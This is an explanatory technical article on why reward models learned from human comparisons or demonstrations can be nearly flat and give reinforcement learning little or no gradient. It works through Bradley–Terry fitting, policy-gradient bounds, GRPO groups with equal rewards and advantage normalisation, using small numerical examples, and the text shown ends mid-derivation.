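# Flat learned rewards: why reward functions trained on preferences or demonstrations can give reinforcement learning no gradient

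## How reward functions are learned and then used for training

A flat learned reward is a reward function, fitted to human judgements or demonstrations, that returns nearly the same number for many different inputs. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever brought higher rewards. If the reward hardly varies, the system has little to learn from and training may stall.

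A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, but many tasks have no such formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function would often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anybody. The paper's alternative is to learn the reward from people. The result is a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to a state, an action or an answer. The system being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over actions or answers, so it may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions.

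### The two stages

The first stage fits a reward model to human data. The second trains a policy to raise the reward model's output.

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, the contractor picked the better clip, rated them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to assign rewards that predicted those choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on those rewards. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The network and the policy trained at the same time, so the contractors kept judging clips of the policy's latest behaviour.

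Language models are trained in much the same way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. OpenAI used the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It then trained the policy against this reward model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. OpenAI could repeat the cycle with new comparisons, but most of the comparison data came from earlier models trained only to imitate written examples. The reward model therefore had to score answers from a policy that differed from the models that produced most of its training data.

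People are asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because comparisons are often easier to give. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. Most readers can pick one, but few could defend giving it a 7 rather than a 6. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning. People still disagree about which output is better; the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

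A learned reward can rank unseen pairs accurately and still train a poor policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward for a robot arm that had to reach a target. It ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, yet a policy trained on it reached the target 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. This reward failed because it favoured the wrong behaviour outside its data. Flat rewards fail for a different reason, but they too can rank pairs accurately.

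### From comparisons to numbers

Take one prompt and four answers, A, B, C and D, which a judge ranks in that order, best first. The ranking contains six pairs: A over B, A over C, and so on down to C over D. It contains nothing about how much better A is than B. To get numbers out of it one needs an assumption that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

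P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. With a margin of 0, A is preferred 50% of the time, with a margin of 1 about 73%, and with a margin of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

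The sigmoid is a modelling choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from one set of assumptions: every answer has a fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, a slightly different function replaces the sigmoid.

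Fitting the reward model then means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the training procedure computes the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and lowers its average over the dataset. With a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3, and climbs to 3.05 when it trails by 3. For a ranking of four answers the InstructGPT procedure averages the loss over all six pairs and handles them together, because the model overfitted when its developers shuffled the pairs into one large pool.

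Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D would fit the judge's ranking. So would 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 0, or 103, 102, 101 and 100.

### Stretches of behaviour

A robot's task unfolds over many steps, and there a person compares clips. Christiano and colleagues give every step its own reward, add up the rewards within each clip, and put the two totals where r(A) and r(B) stood before:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2)

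The loss keeps its form, with a tie counting as half a vote each way.

A corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right, is a convenient test case. The goal is in cell 10. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, though a move left from cell 1 leaves it in place. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The highest possible total reward from cell 1 is −9.

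If two clips both start in cell 5, and the agent walks right to cell 7 in one and left to cell 3 in the other, each clip's rewards total −2. The formula therefore gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a similar pair to argue against summed rewards. They suspect that most people would prefer the clip in which the agent moves toward the goal, and they propose scoring each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the summed version remains attractive because it is simpler to fit and much research already builds on it.

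### Learning from demonstrations

Sometimes the human data are demonstrations of an expert performing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. It replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption with an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given the rewards, such as always taking the best action or taking better actions more often. A good expert's demonstrations contain few examples of doing the task badly, whereas a comparison can include two poor attempts. Demonstrations also require a person who can do the task, which rules out, say, controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike ours. Some methods train a discriminator, a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and derive the reward from its output. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation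 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that neither demonstrations nor comparisons generally determine a single reward function, even with unlimited data. In the corridor, for example, an expert who always walks right would do so whether the reward for each step was −1 or −5.

### From numbers to a better policy

In the second stage the aim is to raise the expected reward, the average over whatever the policy is likely to produce. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that this average rises fastest. For a single prompt it is

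∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

where J is the expected reward, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and E is the average over sampled answers. Lambert reads the product as two pieces. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to push that way. So the algorithm samples some answers, scores them, and pushes each one up in proportion to its score. For a task with many steps the formula has one such term per action, weighted by the total reward of the episode or by the part of it that follows the action.

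The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all answers y. Only π depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), this sum is the average in the formula above. The reward model affects the gradient only through the number it assigns to each sampled answer.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the sum of ∇π(y) over all answers to the gradient. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the extra term vanishes, which means the policy's gradient depends only on differences between rewards.

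Suppose the policy keeps one adjustable score for each of the four answers and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. The gradient for each score is then the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. If all four answers are equally likely and the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5 and the gradients are +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. Rewards of 103, 102, 101 and 100 give the same gradients, while a reward of 3 for every answer makes them all zero.

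The cancellation holds only on average and can fail badly in a small sample. If every reward exceeds 100, training strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline first, such as the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. By the argument above, a baseline that does not depend on the answer does not change the expected gradient, and Lambert notes that it can make the gradient estimate much less noisy.

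The size of the differences between rewards also matters. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but policy gradient training also depends on the size of the differences, because smaller differences produce smaller updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make this training extremely slow.

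RLHF usually also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of the model it started as. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not improve. Because the penalty does not depend on the reward model, it still acts where the learned reward is flat, but there it can only pull the policy back towards its starting point.

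### When a constant does matter

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. It doesn't change the policy gradient either. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, and developers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

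This is harmless for single answers but can be disastrous when the constant is added to every step and episodes vary in length, because a policy that takes more steps collects the constant more often. Knox and colleagues analyze a task like the corridor, where the reward for each step is −1. Adding 2 makes it +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal forever. Adding 1 makes it 0, and all policies tie. Under each of these three rewards, all two-step clips that stop short of the goal have equal totals, so no number of comparisons between such clips could show which reward is right. In their experiments on grid worlds whose episodes end at a goal or a failure, the summed model did catastrophically badly without a workaround. They suggest that this may be part of the reason researchers so often force every episode to run for the same number of steps.

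An agent can learn from a constant reward per step if its actions change how long the episode lasts. The corridor's true reward is −1 on every step, so walking right earns a higher total by ending the episode sooner. If the number of steps is fixed, any constant reward gives every policy the same total, and the gradient is zero.

### Three shapes of reward

In the corridor with fixed-length episodes, a constant reward has the same value in every cell from 1 to 10, so no way of walking is better than any other. A two-valued reward might be 0 up to cell 5 and 1 from cell 6 onwards. An agent that reaches cell 6 by chance can learn to go there on purpose, but cell 6 gives as much reward as the goal, so the agent has nothing to gain by going further. A plateaued reward is constant in one region and varies in another, for instance staying at 0 up to cell 7 and then rising through cells 8, 9 and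 10. An agent that starts in cell 1 and never gets past cell 7 by chance receives the same total whatever it does, so the rising reward can't guide it to the goal.

A constant reward might give all four answers a score of 2. A nearly two-valued reward might give A, B, C and D scores of 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, which ranks every pair correctly but provides almost no incentive to prefer A to B. A reward with a plateau might give A a score of 3 and the other three about 0. A policy that almost never writes A would then get about the same reward for nearly every answer it writes.

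## Three gradients that can vanish

When people say that a flat reward gives "zero gradient", they may mean any of three derivatives. The first is the gradient of the reward model's training loss, which updates the reward model. The second is the derivative of the reward with respect to its input, such as the change in an image's score when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The third is the policy gradient, which updates the policy. Any of the three can vanish while another stays large.

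### The reward model's loss

For a pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

d loss / dm = −(1 − σ(m))

Apart from its sign, this derivative is the probability that the reward model still gives to the wrong choice. The derivative is −0.5 at a margin of 0, about −0.05 at a margin of 3 and about −0.00005 at a margin of 10. Backpropagation multiplies by it when computing the gradient for the reward model's parameters, so a pair with a large margin hardly changes them.

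A constant reward makes every margin 0, so every pair still pushes with a strength of 0.5. The reward stays constant only if these pushes cancel, as when half the judges prefer A to B and half prefer B to A.

If a reward function gives 10 to answers A and B and 0 to C and D, the derivative of the loss is about −0.00005 for the pair A over C and −0.5 for the pair A over B. The loss gradient has almost vanished for A and C, but a policy can still learn from the difference of 10 between their rewards. On a plateau, whether the loss gradient vanishes depends on the data. If the dataset contains no pairs from that region, the loss has no term that could give the reward a slope there.

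Once the developers freeze the reward model, the gradient of its loss plays no part in training the policy.

### The slope of the reward

Some methods train a policy by differentiating through the reward, and image generators are the main example. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over a series of differentiable steps, and a neural reward model is differentiable too. *ImageReFL* (2025) describes the common recipe, which is to generate an image, score it with the reward model, and use the negated score as the loss. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the generator's weights from the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists several variants, including DRaFT, which backpropagates through all the steps or only the last few, and ReFL, which backpropagates through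 a single late step.

These methods need the reward to have a slope. If small changes to the pixels leave the score unchanged, the generator learns nothing from that image, even if a very different image would have scored far higher. Policy gradient methods use only the value of the reward, as *ReDiF* (2025) points out, so they also work with rewards that have no derivative. They suit language models because an answer consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change by infinitesimal amounts.

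Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a step function to show how far the two approaches can diverge. Suppose an agent chooses a number θ, random noise w shifts it, and the reward is 1 if θ + w is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope of this reward is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a method that averages the slopes at sampled points gets zero from every sample. Because every sample gives the same value, the estimate looks perfectly reliable.

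The expected reward still rises smoothly with θ, because a larger θ makes success more likely. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the true derivative is 0.40 at θ = 0 and 0.24 at θ = −1. The policy gradient recovers these values on average, because it compares the rewards of samples on the two sides of the jump.

At θ = −5 the true derivative is about 0.0000015. Noise makes up for the missing slope only if it sometimes carries the agent over the step. Likewise, in the corridor with the two-valued reward, the agent can learn to reach cell 6 only if some of its episodes get there.

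Replacing the step with a steep sigmoid gives the reward a slope, but the slope is concentrated in a narrow band that few samples hit. Suh and colleagues call the result empirical bias. Their simplest example is an estimate that equals 0 with probability 1 − β and 1/β with probability β. Its average is 1, but with β = 0.001, a batch of 100 samples is all zeros about 90% of the time.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues reproduced the effect with a steep sigmoid in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026). On standard robotics tasks, though, they got strong results by controlling the variance of the estimates, without testing for discontinuities, and concluded that empirical bias played a minimal role there.

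A reward model with a sigmoid output can also saturate smoothly. Two good images might then score 0.9990 and 0.9992. The slope of the reward and the difference between the two rewards both shrink, so switching to a policy gradient does not avoid the problem.

### The policy gradient

Consider a policy with only two answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Let p be the probability of the rewarded answer. With a softmax over two scores, p = σ(s), where s is the rewarded answer's score minus the other's. The expected reward is p, so the policy gradient with respect to s is

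dp/ds = p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) has its maximum, 0.25, at p = 0.5, and falls to about 0.001 at p = 0.001. The reward function is the same in both cases, so having only two reward values does not by itself make the gradient zero.

If the two rewards are r₁ and r₀, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). *LongRLVR* (2026) derives the same form for a model that has to select the relevant passages of a long text. For each passage, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected reward between selecting it and leaving it out.

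Either factor can vanish on its own. A constant reward makes r₁ − r₀ zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the policy. A policy that almost always gives the same answer makes p(1 − p) small, however much the rewards differ. The gradient is equally small at p = 0.001 and p = 0.999, but at p = 0.999 this does no harm because the policy can barely improve.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) extends this to three outcomes, where a success earns 1, a fallback answer earns an intermediate reward c, and an error earns 0. Whichever outcome dominates, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the combined probability of the other two. A model that gives the fallback answer 99.9% of the time therefore gets only a very small gradient towards success.

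Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D start out equally likely, with nearly two-valued rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0. The gradients for their scores are +0.125, +0.1225, −0.1225 and −0.125, so the policy first moves away from C and D. Once it has dropped them and writes A and B equally often, it gets most of the available reward, but the gradients are only +0.0025 and −0.0025, so training slows sharply.

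The plateaued reward gives A a score of 3 and the other three answers 0. If all four answers are equally likely, the gradient for A is 0.56. If the policy produces A only once in a thousand answers, the gradient is 0.003. Whether a plateau stops training therefore depends on how likely the policy is to produce each answer.

### The 2023 theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind two years before their paper on reward models as teachers. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

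‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · S^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward for the prompt x, L is the length of the answer in tokens, and S is the standard deviation of the reward over answers sampled from the current policy. The factor γ measures how strongly the model's token scores can respond to a small change in its parameters. If S falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient vanishes whether the likely answers are all equally good or all equally bad.

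This happens because of the softmax, which turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. The gradient for one token's score is that token's probability times the difference between the expected reward if the model picks it and the expected reward before the model picks. If nearly all rewards are close to the average, these differences are small. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the gradient's total size stays small however large the vocabulary is.

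A few answers may still have rewards far from the average, and the proof deals with them separately:

1. Choose a distance c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers whose reward is more than c from the average have a combined probability of at most S²/c².
2. These outlying answers contribute at most 4LγS²/c² to the gradient, because rewards are bounded and the outliers are improbable.
3. The remaining answers contribute at most 2Lγc, because their rewards are all within c of the average.
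4. A smaller c improves the bound in step 3 and worsens the one in step 2. Setting c = S^(2/3) makes both proportional to S^(2/3), and they add up to the bound.

The bound is loose. In the two-answer example with p = 0.001, the standard deviation S is about 0.03 and S^(2/3) is about 0.1, while the actual gradient is 0.001. The theorem shows that a small standard deviation forces a small gradient, but it doesn't guarantee a large gradient when the standard deviation is large.

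Developers of language models often use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead of the plain policy gradient. PPO makes several updates from one batch of answers, and its objective stops rewarding further change once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set fraction δ from its value at the start of the batch. Razin and colleagues show that PPO's gradient differs from the plain one by at most 12Lγ/δ times the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the current policy and the policy that produced the batch. The two policies are identical at the start of each batch, so the distance is zero and the original bound applies unchanged. In 2025 Razin and colleagues extended the bound to the objective with a KL penalty, using the variance of the reward after subtracting the penalty.

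Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, not each prompt's gradient separately, so a prompt with almost equal rewards still contributes little to the update compared with the others.

Imitation avoids this difficulty, but it needs a correct answer to copy. Training the two-answer policy to copy the right answer means lowering −log p, whose gradient with respect to s has size 1 − p. At p = 0.001 that is 0.999, about a thousand times the policy gradient. With very small steps, getting from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes about 1,013 units of time with the reward and about 8 with imitation. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple linear classifier, where the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/S², while the time imitation needs grows at most as fast as the logarithm of 1/S.

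### Groups with equal rewards

Much current training of language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage then replaces the reward in the policy gradient. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, so the group contributes no reward-driven update. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that only the KL penalty, if there is one, remains.

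*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this directly on 190 mathematics problems that a small language model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy is right with probability p. All G rewards are equal with probability

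p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of 8, this is about 92% when p = 0.01 and under 1% when p = 0.5. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that lists a language model's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. They found that 44% of prompts would give no update at a group size of 8, and 17% at a group size of 64. They calculated these shares from the published success rates and did not train a language model.

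The paper describes 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size, because the model solved them either always or never in 64 attempts. But 64 attempts are too few to establish that the model's true success rate is exactly 0% or 100%. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing all 64.

Several methods try to avoid wasting these groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *EP-GRPO* (2026) also describes GRESO and RL-ZVP. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before the policy writes any answers. RL-ZVP builds nonzero advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token. Discarding and skipping save computation, but the policy learns nothing from those prompts.

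*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses another way to reuse a group in which every answer is right, which is to add artificial samples with a reward of 0. With eight right answers, one artificial failure gives each right answer an advantage of 0.33, and eight raise it to 0.97. The larger advantages did not improve performance. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead takes problems that the policy nearly always solves and starts the policy from the opening of a failed answer, where another failure is more likely.

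Adding artificial failures makes sense with a checker, because a score of 1 means an answer is right even if every answer in the group scores 1. With a reward model trained on comparisons, an individual score has no fixed meaning, because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. If the model gives eight answers a score of 2 each, we can't tell from the tie whether they are all good or all bad.

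### Dividing by the standard deviation

A learned reward rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. A flat one gives scores that differ slightly, and the effect of those differences on the gradient depends on the division in the GRPO formula.

Suppose a group contains four copies of A with a reward of 1 and four copies of B with a reward of 0.99. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would have given the same advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the case where seven rewards in a group of eight are equal and one is higher. The odd one out gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35, however small the difference. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes, only the sign of the difference survives. (Many implementations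 add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this mutes differences much smaller than the constant.)

This does not contradict the 2023 theorem, which concerns the gradient of the expected reward. The division changes the objective. Bay and Yearick show that for right-or-wrong rewards the update for a group is

update = (group standard deviation) × (right-minus-wrong direction)

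where the direction is the average of ∇log π over the right answers minus its average over the wrong ones. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, the standard deviation appears squared. In the two-answer example with very large groups, the expected gradient is then √(p(1 − p)) with the division and p(1 − p) without it. At p = 0.001 that is 0.032 against 0.001.

With groups of 8, the gain is much smaller. At p = 0.001, over 99% of groups contain no right answer, and the division cannot help those. In a group with one right answer, the division makes the update about three times as large. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same factor, and up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

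Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a one-parameter policy, in groups of 8. After 150 steps, the policies for the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulated checker made no mistakes, so every difference in that experiment was real.

Normalisation enlarges the 0.01 gap between A and B, which helps the policy learn the difference if A really is slightly better. But the gap may be a reward model error, in which case normalisation turns it into a full-strength update in an arbitrary direction. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of the normalised gradient estimate. This bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the bound, other things being equal.

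Experiments support this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that take many steps and rarely succeed. When every attempt in a group fails, all the variation in reward comes from a tiny auxiliary reward, which the division scales up to full strength. In those experiments, the division alone determined whether runs were catastrophic or benign.

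One compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, each group then counts in proportion to its share of the batch's reward variance, so a nearly flat group has little influence. This limits the damage from noise, but the signal is again weak for a group whose small differences are real.

### Zero, small or rare

Training can stall because the expected gradient is exactly zero, because it is small, or because the signal is too rare to appear in the samples.

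If a reward function scores answers one at a time and gives them all the same reward, the expected policy gradient is exactly zero. Taking more samples or larger steps does not help, because the reward contains no information about which answer is better.

A small expected gradient is a different problem, because more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the same small number. In the two-answer example at p = 0.001, progress is slow even with the exact gradient. Razin and colleagues confirmed this in small tasks where they could calculate the gradient over every possible output.

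In the corridor, the main obstacle can be that the agent rarely reaches the reward. Let the reward be 0 in cells 1 to 7 and 1 in cell 8, and let each episode last seven moves from cell 1. The agent moves right with probability q at every step, and a single adjustable score sets q. It reaches cell 8 only if all seven moves go right, so the expected reward is q⁷ and its gradient with respect to the score is 7q⁷(1 − q). At q = 0.5 the gradient is about 0.027, roughly a ninth of the best value in the two-answer example. But only one episode in 128 reaches cell 8, on average. About 94% of the time, a batch of eight episodes contains only zero rewards, which is also what the agent would see if the reward were 0 everywhere.

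More samples help here, though the number needed can be large. At a 1% success rate, about 300 answers are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs groups of 69 answers to get 95% of the gradient that very large groups would give. At a 50% success rate, groups of 11 are enough.

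## How training on comparisons flattens a reward

The reward functions in the examples so far were given, but a reward model has to learn its reward from comparisons. Comparisons give the order of the answers. The differences between their rewards depend on how the judge errs, the loss, the last layer of the network and which pairs the judge saw, and any of these can flatten the reward.

### Order without spacing

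If a judge never errs, rewards of 1, 0.999, 0.001 and 0 fit the judge's ranking of four answers as well as rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Perfectly consistent choices determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation, which can change the gaps between rewards but not their order.

A small gap between the rewards of A and B slows the policy's training. If training includes a KL penalty of weight β, the gap also affects the final policy. The best policy's odds of A against B are the starting policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a gap of 0.001 multiplies them by 1.002.

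The spacing between rewards also matters without a penalty when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues construct a task in which the agent can take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with an even chance of gaining some amount or losing 10. Whatever the gain, the judge prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing. But the gamble is worth taking only if the gain exceeds 10, so no number of consistent choices between outcomes can determine whether the agent should gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons of stretches of behaviour never determine the reward's scale, and that in some tasks they can't distinguish a reward from any increasing transformation of it that keeps zero at zero.

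Some methods deliberately learn only which item in a pair is better, not by how much. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, which learns weights for a small set of features of behaviour. In its noiseless version, any weights are acceptable if the preferred item in each pair scores higher by at least a small tolerance. EARS then selects new pairs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently. It treats a pair as uninformative if every candidate ranks the same item higher, even if the difference is 1 under one candidate and 10,000 under another (the paper's example).

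### What an inconsistent judge reveals

Real judges are inconsistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model their inconsistency is useful. Solving the model's formula for the margin gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of judgements that favour A. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 predict that A beats B 73% of the time, while rewards of 1, 0.999, 0.001 and 0 predict almost exactly 50%. Enough repeated judgements would tell the two apart.

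A noisy judge of this kind reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues show that if the noise has exactly this form at a known level, and judges compare all possible stretches of behaviour, unlimited data determine the reward for everything that can happen in the task. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states the matching result that choices between whole sequences of states determine the sequences' total rewards up to an additive constant.

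In practice the conditions often fail, most often because judges see each pair only once, and a single vote for A over B doesn't show how often A would be preferred. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that also uses the Bradley–Terry model. The leaderboard ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. The reward model has to make up the difference by pooling votes over similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that if preferences vary smoothly with the answers' features, a suitable network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow.

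The method also fails when the noise doesn't depend on how different the options are. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning simulated robot tasks from comparisons, includes a simulated judge who has a 10% chance of picking the wrong clip in every comparison. If such a judge compared the four answers many times, every pair would split 90 to 10. The best Bradley–Terry fit to those splits gives the answers rewards of about 3.9, 2.5, 1.3 and 0. The fit would be the same if B were nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, because every pair would still split 90 to 10.

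Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work tested its methods with simulated judges who never make mistakes. Those experiments trained reward models on labels that record only which option was better, not by how much.

### Margins that grow without limit

A large network can often fit a set of one-off comparisons perfectly. Comparisons are separable if some reward function that the network can represent ranks every training pair correctly. Each doubling of that reward doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite reward minimizes the loss. When each answer has its own free score, a finite optimum exists only if every way of dividing the answers into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. Comparisons that all agree with a single ranking don't meet this condition, because the top-ranked answer never loses.

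The margins keep growing, but their growth slows sharply because the gradient of the loss with respect to a margin m has size σ(−m), which is only 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If a margin starts at 0 and grows at this rate, it reaches m after e^m + m − 1 units of time, which is about 152 units for a margin of 5 and about 22,000 for a margin of 10. So the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of training time.

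*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. This drift is the opposite of a reward becoming constant, since the gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers keeps widening. The paper proves that a penalty derived from a prior gives the loss a finite optimum.

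If every answer in the four-answer example has its own score and training covers all six pairs, the gaps between neighbouring answers all grow at about the same pace. The rewards then approach even spacing, so the growing margins don't flatten them. Flattening starts when the network scores answers by shared features.

A reward model might have two features, relevance and precision, with a weight for each. In every training pair, the preferred answer leads by 1 in relevance and by 0.1 in precision. Both weights start at zero and grow in proportion to those leads, so the weight on relevance stays ten times as large. When the margin, the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair, reaches 5, the weights are 4.95 and 0.495. Two equally relevant answers that differ by 0.1 in precision then have rewards only 0.05 apart. Doubling that gap requires doubling the margin, which takes about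 145 times as much training. The reward therefore has nearly two values, one for relevant answers and one for irrelevant ones, even though the model has no limit on its output.

The reward model stops learning the fine distinction between relevant answers only because the dataset consists of easy pairs. Comparisons between two such answers would keep it learning, since a pair with a margin of 0.05 still gives a gradient of magnitude 0.49 with respect to the margin, over 70 times that from a pair with a margin of 5.

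### Bounded outputs

Some reward models limit their output with a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1, or with tanh, a similar S-shaped function that keeps it between −1 and 1. This stops the margins from growing forever, but the loss may push the rewards of several answers to the same end of the fixed range.

The following calculation, which does not come from a published paper, uses the four answers to show when this happens. The rewards lie between −H and H, a judge ranks the answers in the order A, B, C, D, and the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to all six pairs.

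1. A higher reward for A improves all three of its comparisons, so A gets H. By the same argument D gets −H.
2. Reversing the ranking and the signs of all the rewards leaves the log-likelihood unchanged. Since the log-likelihood is also concave, the optimum is symmetric. B gets some value b and C gets −b.
3. As a function of b, the log-likelihood is 2 log σ(H − b) + 2 log σ(H + b) + log σ(2b), plus a constant. The first term covers the pairs A–B and C–D, which favour a small b. The other two cover A–C, B–D and B–C, which favour a large one.
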